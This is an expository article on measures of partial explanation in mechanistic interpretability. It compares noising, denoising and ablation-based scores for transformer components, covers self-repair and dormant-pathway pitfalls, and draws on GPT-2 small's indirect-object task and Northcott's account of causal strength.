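# Measures of partial explanation for the components of neural networks

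## What it means for a component to explain part of a behaviour

A measure of partial explanation is a number for how much of a given behaviour one part of a neural network accounts for. Such measures belong to mechanistic interpretability, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes as reverse engineering a trained network's computations into algorithms and concepts that people can understand. A typical finding is "this part accounts for 30% of the model's preference for the right answer". The part, called a component, can be anything in the network that a researcher can intervene on by itself. Researchers compute these percentages in several ways, which can give different results.

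### Transformers and interventions

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the next steps in terms of a running vector at each token position, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in, so at any depth the stream equals the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have added.

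A layer has two stages. In the first, several attention heads work in parallel and move information between positions. For each token, a head computes weights for that token and each one before it, takes a weighted average of what it reads at those positions, transforms the result, and adds it to the stream. In the second stage, an MLP layer (a small feed-forward network) processes each position separately and adds its output. If *x* is the stream entering a layer with twelve heads, the heads turn it into *x* + *h*₁(*x*) + … + *h*₁₂(*x*), and the MLP layer then reads that sum and adds to it. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and rescaling them to sum to one gives the next-token probabilities.

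Attention heads and MLP layers are the coarser components, and neurons and learned features are the finer ones. Neurons are the individual units inside an MLP layer. Learned features are directions in activation space, each of which ideally represents one property of the input. Researchers turned to features because many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

Since the residual stream is a sum, one can calculate each head's direct contribution to the logits, apart from a rescaling step just before the end. A head can also affect the logits indirectly, because later components read the same stream. If a head in layer 9 writes something different, the heads in layers 10 and 11 receive a different input and may change what they write. The sum for a single run does not show how they would change.

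To test whether a component explains part of a behaviour, researchers run the model up to that component, overwrite its activation (the value it takes on that run) and let the rest of the run continue. In an ablation, the new value is uninformative, such as zero, a mean over many inputs or a random sample. In activation patching, it is the value that the same component took on a second, chosen prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends patching for most purposes because it is more selective. For example, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" name different landmarks but share a language and ask for the same kind of fact, so patching between them picks out activations that carry information about the landmark, whereas zeroing the same activations would also remove anything else they carried.

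### Indirect object identification

The standard test case is a behaviour of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards, with twelve layers of twelve attention heads each. Given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, and not "John", the subject. Few behaviours of any model have been studied as much. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the task and generated sentences for it from 15 templates.

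They measured the behaviour by the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences the difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses the task, reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model. The lower figure would be unsurprising if the correct name must have the highest logit in the whole vocabulary to count as accurate, rather than just a higher logit than the other name.

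A logit difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The measure is useful for assigning partial credit for two reasons. Subtracting one logit from the other cancels anything that raises both equally, such as the effect of a component that only detects that a name should come next. Apart from rescaling, the difference is also additive in the same way as the residual stream, so a head that writes a fixed amount in favour of "Mary" gets the same direct credit whatever the other heads do. However, Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the difference can rise because the wrong answer's logit fell, so a patch that only damages a model that was confidently answering "John" will look like a step towards "Mary".

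The algorithm that Wang and colleagues attribute to the model finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the one that is left. Duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition. S-inhibition heads move this signal to the end of the sentence, where it reduces attention to "John". Name mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy that name into the output. The three name mover heads are 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero). When the researchers gave these heads single names, the input name was among the top five logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

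Two further heads, 10.7 and 11.10, are negative name movers, which also attend to the names but lower the logit of the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that this helps the model to hedge, since confident mistakes incur a high loss in training. Any score for components therefore has to allow for negative values and for a few components together accounting for more than 100% of the behaviour.

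When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages from similar sentences about three unrelated people, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads now wrote the name in their place. The researchers labelled eight of these heads backup name movers, of which four closely resemble the originals and the other four vary in what they do. The negative name movers also contributed to the recovery. They reduced the logit difference less than before, and one of them, 10.7, began to increase it. It is unclear why the model has these backups. The researchers guess that they result from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network and so rewards robustness to damage.

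Yet the same study had identified the name movers by their large effect on the output. It used path patching, which changes only what a head sends directly to the logits and freezes every other head at its original value. By that test, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 contribute more to the right answer than any other heads in the model. When the other heads can change in response, the three together account for a twentieth of the behaviour. Both measurements are correct, but they differ in how the rest of the network can change when the researcher changes the component.

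A circuit is a set of components and connections that researchers propose as the cause of a behaviour. The circuit for this task has 26 heads in seven classes, including the backup and negative name movers. When all other heads are ablated, it retains 87% of the logit difference, a share called its faithfulness. Faithfulness is measured for the whole circuit, so it doesn't show how much each head contributes.

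### Clean and corrupted prompts, and the four runs

Patching needs a clean prompt, on which the behaviour occurs, and a matching corrupted prompt, on which it does not. For the sentence about the milk, the usual corruption replaces the second "John" with "Mary": "John and Mary went to the store. Mary gave a bottle of milk to". The right answer is now "John", but the measure is still "Mary" minus "John", so it swings from clearly positive to clearly negative. Zhang and Nanda (2023) build their corrupted prompts this way in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, and Nanda works through a nearly identical pair in *Attribution Patching*. One can also replace the names with three unrelated ones. No name then repeats, so the task disappears and the prompt gives little basis for favouring "Mary" or "John".

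The choice of prompts matters because a component's score can reflect only what differs between them. Swapping "John" for "Mary" changes which name repeats, but a name still repeats. A head that detects only that some name has occurred twice would therefore behave identically on both prompts and score zero, however much the model depends on it. The same head could score highly if one of the prompts had three unrelated names instead.

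Once the pair is fixed, the output depends on the background, which is the state of everything other than the component, and on the value of the component. Let *f* be the resulting logit difference. Each argument of *f* can be clean or corrupted, which gives four runs.

| Run | What the researcher does |
|---|---|
| *f*(clean, clean) | runs the clean prompt and changes nothing |
| *f*(clean, corrupted) | runs the clean prompt, but gives the component its value from the corrupted prompt |
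| *f*(corrupted, clean) | runs the corrupted prompt, but gives the component its value from the clean prompt |
| *f*(corrupted, corrupted) | runs the corrupted prompt and changes nothing |

The first and last runs involve no intervention, so their results are the same for every component in the model, and only the two mixed runs can distinguish one component from another. The difference between the first and last runs, *f*(clean, clean) − *f*(corrupted, corrupted), is the whole of the behaviour to be explained. Researchers commonly divide by this difference to express a score as a share of the behaviour. When they ablate instead of patching, zero or the mean replaces the corrupted value.

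In a clean background, the prompt fixes everything upstream of the component, but everything downstream recomputes after the intervention, which allows backup heads to compensate. *Partial Explanations in Social Science* (Northcott, 2012) makes a parallel point about causes in general in a note, where it allows background conditions to shift between the two cases being compared only if the change in the cause produces the shift. Ordinary patching meets that condition. Path patching is stricter because it also blocks most of the downstream changes.

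Suppose that for some head the four runs, in the order of the table, give 3, 2.5, −1 and −3, so the whole gap is 6. Corrupting the head in the clean run lowers the result by 0.5, a twelfth of the gap. Restoring the head in the corrupted run raises it by 2, a third of the gap. The two fractions differ even though the head, the prompts and the measure are the same.

### Two senses of partial explanation

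Whether "a twelfth" or "a third" is the better answer depends partly on what "partial explanation" means. Northcott, a philosopher of science, distinguishes two senses of the phrase in discussing questions such as how much of a rise in the murder rate is explained by unemployment.

Northcott calls an explanation partial when the cause it cites makes some, but not all, of the difference to the outcome. This is the sense that matters to anyone planning an intervention. If causes are things that make a difference, a fuller explanation can add nothing to a cause that makes all the difference. Northcott rejects another reading, on which an explanation is partial unless it lists every cause of an event, because no explanation could meet that standard. That someone struck a match seems to explain fully why it is alight, even if nobody mentions the oxygen or the friction.

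His first objection is somewhat weaker for a neural network. A model has a finite number of parts, and a researcher can record the exact value of every one, so a complete list is possible, as it never is for a murder rate. The search for a full circuit is partly a search for such a list. But a list doesn't show how much each part contributes. Head 9.9 counts as one head out of 144, and so does a head that does nothing for the task. Scores are meant to distinguish the two, which requires the second sense of "partial explanation", the one used from here on.

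The second sense also requires a contrast, an alternative to compare the cause with. Northcott's measure of causal strength is the outcome given the actual value of the cause minus the outcome given a specified alternative value, with the same background in both. For a component, the corrupted prompt supplies the alternative value. A historian applying the measure can use only the background that actually occurred, but a researcher studying a network can make the comparison in both the clean and the corrupted background, and gets a difference from each.

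### Three families of score

Most scores in use fall into three families. The noising effect is the part of the behaviour that disappears when a component takes its corrupted value in an otherwise clean run. The denoising effect is the part that returns when a component takes its clean value in an otherwise corrupted run. Scores based on probability measure how much a component raises the probability of the output.

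Researchers often describe the first two with the logical terms "necessary" and "sufficient". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, calls a component necessary if the behaviour disappears without it, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Ablation tests for necessity, and patching into a corrupted run tests for sufficiency. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) more cautiously treats both as relative to the interventions and contexts tried, rather than as fixed properties of the component, partly because redundant pathways can make a feature that the model uses look dispensable. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that sufficiency does not entail necessity, and that a claim of necessity is not well defined until one specifies what is held fixed.

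In practice, researchers often ignore these distinctions. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) compares patching with ablations that edit a model's weights, and observes that researchers read both as evidence for the same informal claim, that a given component carries a given behaviour. If there is one such fact about each component, then noising, denoising and probability scores are three ways to measure it and should rank the heads of GPT-2 small in roughly the same order. If there is not, a ranking by any one of them needs its own justification. The open questions are therefore whether the three families measure the same thing and whether any of them justifies ranking components.

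## Scoring a component by what is lost without it

A natural way to find out what a component contributes is to take the contribution away and measure the loss. The noising effect is the loss when one component takes its corrupted value in the clean run:

noising effect = *f*(clean, clean) − *f*(clean, corrupted)

A component that works against the right answer gets a negative score, because the model does better without it.

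### The noising effect as causal strength

Northcott's measure of causal strength has the same form, with *y* as the outcome:

causal strength = *y*(actual) − *y*(contrast)

The noising effect is Northcott's causal strength applied to a component of a network. The outcome is the logit difference, the actual value is the component's clean activation, and the contrast is its corrupted activation, with both values evaluated in the clean background.

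Northcott holds the background constant so that the formula isolates one cause. If the wind gusts just as someone kicks a ball, the ball's acceleration shows only the combined effect of the kick and the wind. Social scientists can never repeat a case under exactly the same conditions, so they can only approximate the formula with data from similar cases. But a researcher can rerun a network with one activation changed and compute both terms exactly.

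The formula reflects the idea that a cause makes a difference to its effect. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability research takes a theory of this kind for granted, the counterfactual theory of the philosopher David Lewis. For Lewis, an event E causally depends on an event C if E would occur given C and would not occur without C. The clean run shows that the behaviour occurs when the component is in its normal state, and the noising effect measures how much of the behaviour is lost when the component is not in that state.

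The argument for scoring components this way is that researchers usually want to explain why the model favoured "Mary" on a prompt where it did so. The noising effect measures the component with the others starting from their clean state, as they did in that run. Someone planning an intervention also needs this number, since it gives the result of directly changing only this component.

The logit difference is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "Mary" to that of "John", so a noising effect of 1 means that the component multiplies this ratio by about 2.7. Northcott's formula also handles ratios by taking the logarithm of the outcome.

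Noising effects need not add up to the whole behaviour, which can look like double counting. Northcott defends this with the example of the battle of Waterloo, assuming that neither the British nor the Prussians could have beaten Napoleon alone. If either army is removed, Napoleon is not defeated, so each has a causal strength of 1, even if the British had ten times as many soldiers. Likewise, if disabling either head A or head B removes a behaviour, both heads score 100%, and each score correctly gives the effect of disabling that head.

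A component's causal strength depends on the outcome being measured, so a component that hardly affects the logits may matter a great deal to an intermediate step. Mueller gives an example from Pythia 70M, a small language model that can continue numbered lists. An earlier study had found a learned feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but the circuit it identified included nothing that fed into this feature. Mueller repeated the analysis using the feature's activation instead of the logit difference as the outcome. The new circuit contained features for particular numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences.

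### Choosing a replacement value

The strength of a cause also depends on its contrast, the alternative it is compared with. Northcott uses this to explain why people blame a fire on a gas leak and not on the oxygen in the room. They compare the fire with normal days, when the room also had oxygen. For a component, the contrast is the value that researchers put in its place, and they use at least five kinds of value.

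Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. It can delete information about the prompt that the component carried. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing, so that the model processes the prompt as if it were a different one or receives a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Only the damage from deletion measures what the component contributed.

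Zero ablation tests what the model would do if the component added nothing to the residual stream. It needs no second prompt, but zero may be far from anything the component normally outputs. If a head writes almost the same vector on every input and later layers rely on that vector, zeroing the head could greatly harm performance even though the head carries no information about the names. Mueller notes that researchers generally consider zero ablation unprincipled, except for units whose default value is zero, such as the features found by a sparse autoencoder (an auxiliary network that splits activations into features).

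Mean ablation tests what would happen if the component kept its typical output but stopped responding to the prompt. The head with the constant output would now score zero. The typical output depends on which prompts are averaged. Averaging over general text removes the information that the sentence is about two people and a gift, while averaging over sentences from the same template keeps it.

In resample ablation, researchers replace the component's value with the one it had on another, randomly drawn input. This tests what the model would do if only this component had processed the other input. The value is realistic, but it may carry specific false information, such as a third name. The result also varies from draw to draw, so researchers average over several.

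Using the value from a matched corrupted prompt tests one alternative, for example that this head had responded as it does when "Mary" is the repeated name. This is the closest match to Northcott's formula, because the researcher chooses the contrast. However, Li and Janson point out that matched prompts may be difficult or impossible to construct for more general behaviours. They add that the replacement still depends on the prompt, so it can pass on useful information. That is a drawback for measuring everything a component does, but not for measuring what it contributes to the choice between two names.

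Li and Janson's own proposal, optimal ablation, replaces the activation with the constant that does the least damage. If *M*(*x*) is the model's normal output on a prompt *x*, *M*(*x*, *a*) is its output with the component fixed at *a*, and *L* is a measure of how far apart two outputs are, the replacement is

*a*\* = the value of *a* that minimises the average of *L*(*M*(*x*, *a*), *M*(*x*)) over the task's prompts

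Li and Janson find the optimal constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean. Optimal ablation measures how well the model could do without any information from this component about the prompt. No replacement that ignores the prompt can give a smaller average loss than the best constant. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, each of which gives an average loss at least as large as the best one, so the mixture does too. If zero ablation causes more damage than optimal ablation, they therefore attribute the excess entirely to spoofing.

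They compared the methods on indirect object identification, scoring the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small. They corrupted the prompts by replacing the names with random ones.

| Replacement value | Loss under optimal ablation as a share of the loss under this method (median component) | Rank correlation with scores from corrupted prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
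| Random resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over corrupted prompts | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Matched corrupted prompt | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zeroing does about nine times as much damage as substituting the best constant. Zero ablation also ranks the components in a noticeably different order, so the scores do not differ only by a common factor. The 0.907 for optimal ablation counts in its favour only if corrupted prompts are a good standard. Li and Janson think they are where suitable prompts exist. The losses in the table measure the distance from the model's normal output, so they are not directly comparable with changes in the logit difference.

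Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, have since put replacement values on a common scale. Take a single activation that is *a* on the clean prompt and *a*′ on the corrupted one, with midpoint *m*. A replacement value *v* then corresponds to the dose

λ(*v*) = 2(*m* − *v*) / (*a*′ − *a*)

The clean value has a dose of +1, the corrupted value −1 and the midpoint 0. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on the clean prompt and 2 on the corrupted one. Zeroing it gives a dose of −2, which overshoots the corrupted value. If the activation is instead 2 on the clean prompt and 6 on the corrupted one, zeroing gives a dose of +2, which strengthens the signal the researcher meant to remove.

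Mean ablation gives a dose of about 0 on average when the dataset is balanced, but the dose can be large for a pair of prompts on which the activation hardly differs. Ahmad and colleagues found doses with magnitudes up to 5.1. Random resampling from a balanced set of prompts has a roughly equal chance of changing nothing or swapping the signal completely. An optimal constant is also a single value for all prompts, so its dose varies too. Only the matched corrupted value gives the same dose, −1, on every pair.

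Zeroing each head in turn perturbs the heads by different amounts, which can distort a ranking based on the resulting effects. This is a good reason to use corrupted prompts wherever matched pairs exist. Where they do not, optimal ablation at least avoids the extra damage caused by a poorly chosen constant.

### Self-repair

Even with a better replacement value, later components can still react to the change. Wang and colleagues had seen this when they disabled the three name mover heads and the logit difference fell by only 5%. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured it systematically in a 7-billion-parameter, 32-layer language model from the Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played.

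For each prompt, they first recorded how much every layer directly added to the logit of the model's top answer. They then replaced one layer's output with its outputs on 15 other prompts and recorded the later layers' direct contributions again. The compensation is the sum of the changes in those later contributions. They expected an ablation to lower the logit by at least the layer's direct contribution, since it should also disrupt whatever depends on the layer. For most layers and prompts, it lowered the logit by less.

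In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, compensation restored about 70% of the lost logit. Part of this came from a later attention layer that increased its contribution, which is the Hydra effect proper. The rest came from later MLP layers, which normally reduce the top answer's logit but reduced it less after the ablation. The balance shifted with depth, and when the researchers ablated layer 23, almost all of the response came from the MLP layers. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation for backups, contrary to Wang and colleagues' guess.

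In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the backup heads in GPT-2 small compensate for the loss of the name movers. Removing the three name movers reduced the logit difference by 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29. When they also froze the eight known backup heads at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by another 0.57. The backup heads had therefore compensated for about two thirds of a loss that would otherwise have been 0.85.

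Whether such compensation makes the noising effect misleading depends on the mechanism. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model. Let the output be *y* = *x* + *f*(*x*), where *x* is the component's contribution, normally equal to *u*, and *f* is the response of the later layers. In one version, *f*(*x*) = −*x*, so the later layers always erase the contribution. In the other, *f* is a backup that is 0 when *x* has its normal value and becomes *u* when *x* changes. Setting *x* to zero leaves the output unchanged in both versions, so the noising effect is zero. That score is right for erasure, because the component never made any net difference to the output. It is misleading for the backup, because the component produced the whole output before it was removed.

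Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair mostly resembles the erasure case. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, swapping one or two neurons to their values on the opposite statement reduced the margin for the right answer by 53% to 57%. The researchers then changed these core neurons in steps and measured how much 81 later units, mostly individual neurons, contributed at each dose. A backup that switches on after damage should stay flat and then rise. A unit that always responds to the core should follow a straight line:

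contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the unit contributes regardless of the core, and γ is how strongly the unit responds to the core's signal. If γ is negative, the unit supports the answer more as that signal weakens.

Of the 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well, with an *R*² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. One neuron in Gemma changed from opposing the right answer by 2.1 to supporting it by 3.9 over the range of doses. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed a line, all with negative slopes. Gong and colleagues' results are compatible with this, since the backup heads already contributed to the answer in the intact model and responded more strongly as more name movers were removed.

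If later layers always offset part of a component's contribution, a small noising effect accurately measures the net difference the component makes. This is the best defence of the measure against the objection from self-repair, but the evidence for it is still narrow. Ahmad and colleagues studied only one task besides indirect object identification, and chose units whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. They acknowledge that some components elsewhere may be inactive until something fails. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model as a component that does nothing, so no score based on those quantities could distinguish the two.

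### Incomplete compensation

McGrath and colleagues reply to the objection more simply that compensation is usually less than 100%. Past layer 13, the compensation was smaller than the direct contribution at every layer, so ablating a component still leaves a visible loss. Lewis's theory supports inferring a causal role from that loss because, as Mueller explains, Lewis regards counterfactual dependence as sufficient for causation, though not necessary. A component with a clear noising effect therefore matters, but the lack of one doesn't rule out a causal role, particularly if another component would have been enough by itself.

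Noising can rank components in the wrong order if later layers compensate for some more than others. If a component directly contributes *d* and later layers restore a share *c* of what is lost, its noising effect is (1 − *c*)*d*. If *c* were the same for all components, every score would shrink in proportion and the ranking would not change. But suppose head A contributes 2 with 70% compensation, and head B contributes 1 with none. Their noising effects are 0.6 and 1, so head A ranks second even though it contributes twice as much.

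McGrath and colleagues' data suggest that *c* does vary. Compensation tracked the direct contribution closely only in the middle layers, and the last layers have few layers after them that could respond. McGrath and colleagues also warn that more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation. If so, the errors would fall mainly at the top of the ranking, where researchers look first. Backup heads can also be hard to find by ablating one head at a time. When Gong and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by what the model lost when each was ablated alone, a known backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head only 60% of the time. A random order would give 50%, and a ranking that accounted for how each head's effect grew once the name movers were removed gave 94%.

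The ranking of A and B still correctly shows which head would hurt the model more if it alone were removed, so someone who wants to prune one head should remove A. The ranking is wrong only if it is read as showing which head wrote more of the answer into the residual stream in the clean run, and researchers should not present noising effects that way.

### Level and contrast

Ablation and patching can disagree even when no component compensates for another. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* demonstrates this in an idealised network where each component adds a fixed direction to the stream, scaled by a coefficient that depends on the prompt. The model chooses answer A if the final score is positive and answer B if it is negative. If component *i* has coefficient α*ᵢ* and changes the score by β*ᵢ* per unit, then on a prompt where the model answers B:

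- ablating the component changes the score by −β*ᵢ*α*ᵢ*(B)
- patching in its value from a prompt where the model answers A changes the score by β*ᵢ*(α*ᵢ*(A) − α*ᵢ*(B))

Ablation measures a component's contribution on one prompt, and patching measures the difference between its contributions on two. Either can be large when the other is small. Suppose a positive score means the model answers A and a negative score means it answers B. Two components each contribute −0.5 on the B prompt and +1 on the A prompt, and the total score on the B prompt is −1. Ablating either component raises the score to −0.5, so the model still answers B. Patching in either component's contribution from the A prompt raises the score to +0.5, so the answer changes to A. An ablation study would show that neither component is necessary, and a patching study would show that each is sufficient, even though no other component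 compensated for the ablated one.

The theory is about ablations that edit a model's weights, but for a single component this makes no difference, because removing a direction from the component's output weights gives exactly the same values throughout the network as removing its contribution from the activation. In this idealised network, the disagreement comes from the replacement value. If the researcher also measured the loss with the matched value, by putting a component's B value into the A run, the score would fall by 1.5, the same amount it rises when the A value is put into the B run.

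These results assume that removing a component leaves the outputs of the others unchanged. In a transformer, removing a head changes the input to the MLP that follows it, so the assumption fails even within a single layer. The study measured this interaction in 39 ablation experiments on small transformers trained on a synthetic task. The larger the interaction, the worse the idealised network predicted the real one's behaviour, with a rank correlation of −0.83. In the first 14 experiments, a clear threshold seemed to separate the cases the theory described from those it did not, but the threshold did not hold in the other 25.

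## Scoring a component by what it restores

The denoising effect reverses the noising test. It starts from the corrupted run and measures how much of the behaviour one component's clean value brings back:

denoising effect = *f*(corrupted, clean) − *f*(corrupted, corrupted)

A component's score is the share of the whole gap that its clean value restores, so it scores 100% if that value restores the full behaviour, even though everything else started from the corrupted prompt. This score is still a causal strength in Northcott's sense, but it is measured in the corrupted background.

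### Redundant components

The strongest case for denoising comes from networks in which two components can each do the same job. Suppose heads A and B can each write "Mary" into the residual stream, and either is enough for a logit difference of 3. On the corrupted prompt, neither head writes it, and the difference is −3. If a researcher corrupts only head A in the clean run, head B still writes "Mary" and the difference stays at 3, so head A's noising effect is 0. Head B's is also 0 for the same reason, even though the two heads together produce the whole behaviour.

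Giving head A its clean value in the corrupted run raises the difference from −3 to 3, so head A scores 100%, as does head B. Denoising finds both heads because it tests each one while the other is corrupted and can't stand in for it. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore consider denoising the better tool for parallel components such as backup heads.

Denoising also suits researchers who want to produce a behaviour. If restoring one activation alone brings back a fact that the model has lost, changing the model at that point may be enough to change the fact it recalls.

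Denoising helps with backups that would otherwise hide a component's contribution, but it does not eliminate self-repair, since the later layers still recompute after the patch. If those layers offset a component's signal in proportion to its strength, as many of the units that Ahmad and colleagues tested did, they will also offset part of a restored signal.

### Causal tracing

An early use of denoising was to find where language models store facts, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, called their method causal tracing. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) describes it as three runs:

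1. The model reads the intact prompt, and the researchers record the probability of the right answer.
2. They add random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens ("The Eiffel Tower") and record the probability again.
3. They repeat the noisy run, but force the model's state at one layer and one token to take its value from the intact run.

The rise in the answer's probability from the second run to the third is a denoising effect, measured in probability instead of logit difference. Repeating the third run for each layer and token shows where the fact can be restored.

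Meng and colleagues then checked their tracing results by rewriting facts in the weights of MLP layers. The rewrites worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, which agreed well with the tracing. They took this as confirmation that the MLP layers there store the facts.

A restored state can affect the answer through later attention heads or later MLP layers. To separate the two, a "severed" version of the experiment holds the MLP outputs at their corrupted values while inserting the clean state. Any effect that remains cannot have passed through those MLP layers.

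Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers have rarely used random noise since then, because it does not always remove the behaviour. With slightly weaker noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still recover the right answer, which leaves little for any component to restore. A matched corrupted prompt avoids this problem by giving the model a different question to answer.

### The "Nobel Peace Prize" example

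Denoising can also miss components that the behaviour depends on. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using only two components. An attention head in the first layer copies the vector for "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer detects the combination of the two words and raises the logit of "Prize".

Suppose the corrupted prompts are pairs of random words. Noising finds every part of this circuit, because corrupting the head, the neuron or the vector for either word breaks the completion. Denoising finds only the neuron. Restoring the neuron restores the completion because its clean value already reflects everything the head and the two words contributed. If only the head is restored, the neuron receives "Nobel" with a random word and does not respond.

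The result changes if the corrupted prompt replaces only "Nobel" and keeps "Peace". Restoring the head now gives the neuron both words, so the head scores 100% too. If the neuron either responds fully or not at all, the scores are:

| Component | Noising, both words replaced | Denoising, both words replaced | Denoising, only "Nobel" replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector for "Nobel" | 100% | 0% | 100% |
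| Vector for "Peace" | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Attention head | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Neuron | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Heimersheim and Nanda conclude that denoising finds a cross-section of a circuit, meaning a set of points that everything relevant passes through. They also apply this to the connections between components. Restoring the connections from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron is enough to bring back "Prize". To preserve "Prize" while corrupting everything else, a researcher has to leave both of those connections clean, as well as the one from the head to the neuron.

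Denoising scores therefore favour late components, which get credit for what earlier ones computed. In the extreme case, restoring the whole residual stream at the final position after the last layer always scores 100%, since the logits depend on nothing else. That score gives no information about how the model found the answer. But a late state scores well only if it can still affect the output. At any earlier position, restoring the state after the last layer scores zero, because no later component uses it.

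Results from a small protein model show that late states have an advantage in patching and that the contrast between the two runs matters. *Retrieval and competition* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) studied ESM2-8M, a six-layer transformer that fills in missing amino acids. When the first amino acid is missing, the model usually predicts methionine, which most proteins begin with. The researchers patched activations from runs with the gap at the start into runs with the gap elsewhere. Restoring the state at the gap in layer 6, the last layer, fully restored the prediction of methionine. Patching the marker at the beginning of the sequence had little effect, even though a head in layer 6 reads the methionine signal from that marker. The marker's state is almost the same wherever the gap is, so the patch barely changed it.

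A ranking of components by denoising effect is easiest to interpret when the components are at similar depths. A high score shows that the network has combined the relevant information by that point, and an earlier component with a low score may have supplied much of it.

### Dormant pathways

A more serious objection is that a patch may restore the behaviour through a route the intact model does not use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen when researchers patch a single direction in a component's activation instead of all of it. Such patches are common because learned features are directions.

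Their simplest example is a network that outputs whatever number it receives. It turns an input *x* into three hidden values and then combines them:

hidden values = (*x*, 0, *x*)

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = *x*

The third value carries the input to the output. The first also equals *x*, but it is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, since it is always 0. We can patch the direction that weights the first two values equally from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. The hidden values in the second run start as (1, 0, 1). The two runs differ by 4 in the first value and by 0 in the second, and the patch spreads this difference evenly over both, giving (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, matching the run with input 5, although the patch did not change the third value, which normally determines the output.

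Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. The S-inhibition heads send the name movers a position signal, which indicates whether to avoid the first or the second name in the sentence. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little to the task. Makelov and colleagues searched its activations for the direction that best transfers the position signal between prompts with the names in opposite orders. For comparison, they searched the residual stream after layer 8, which does carry the signal. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference. At 100%, the model no longer favours either name on average.

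| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output. Patching the whole MLP activation even makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. Every update at a token's position is added to this stream, so the signal from an earlier component cannot bypass the patch.

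One reply is that whether a direction counts as "dormant" or "disconnected" depends only on the choice of coordinates. Makelov and colleagues concede this for the three-value network, where rotating the coordinates makes the suspicious direction the one that carries the signal. In GPT-2, however, such a rotation would have to mix activations from the MLP and the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model.

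Another reply is that the MLP may carry the signal in two directions that normally cancel out, in which case the patch reveals a mechanism instead of creating one. Makelov and colleagues accept that this account is mathematically equivalent to their own, but think it implausible because their results suggest that almost every MLP between two communicating components would contain such a pair of directions. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. Random weights have not learned any mechanism, so this is good evidence that a successful patch along an optimised direction does not reveal one.

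The problem also weakens the confirmation Meng and colleagues offered for causal tracing. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found directions that changed which fact the model recalled, but these directions lost their effect when the disconnected part was removed. They also showed that the method Meng and colleagues used to rewrite facts is approximately equivalent to intervening on one direction. A rewrite can therefore succeed in a layer that does not store the fact. This would explain why Hase and colleagues had earlier found that rewriting works even in layers where the fact is supposedly absent.

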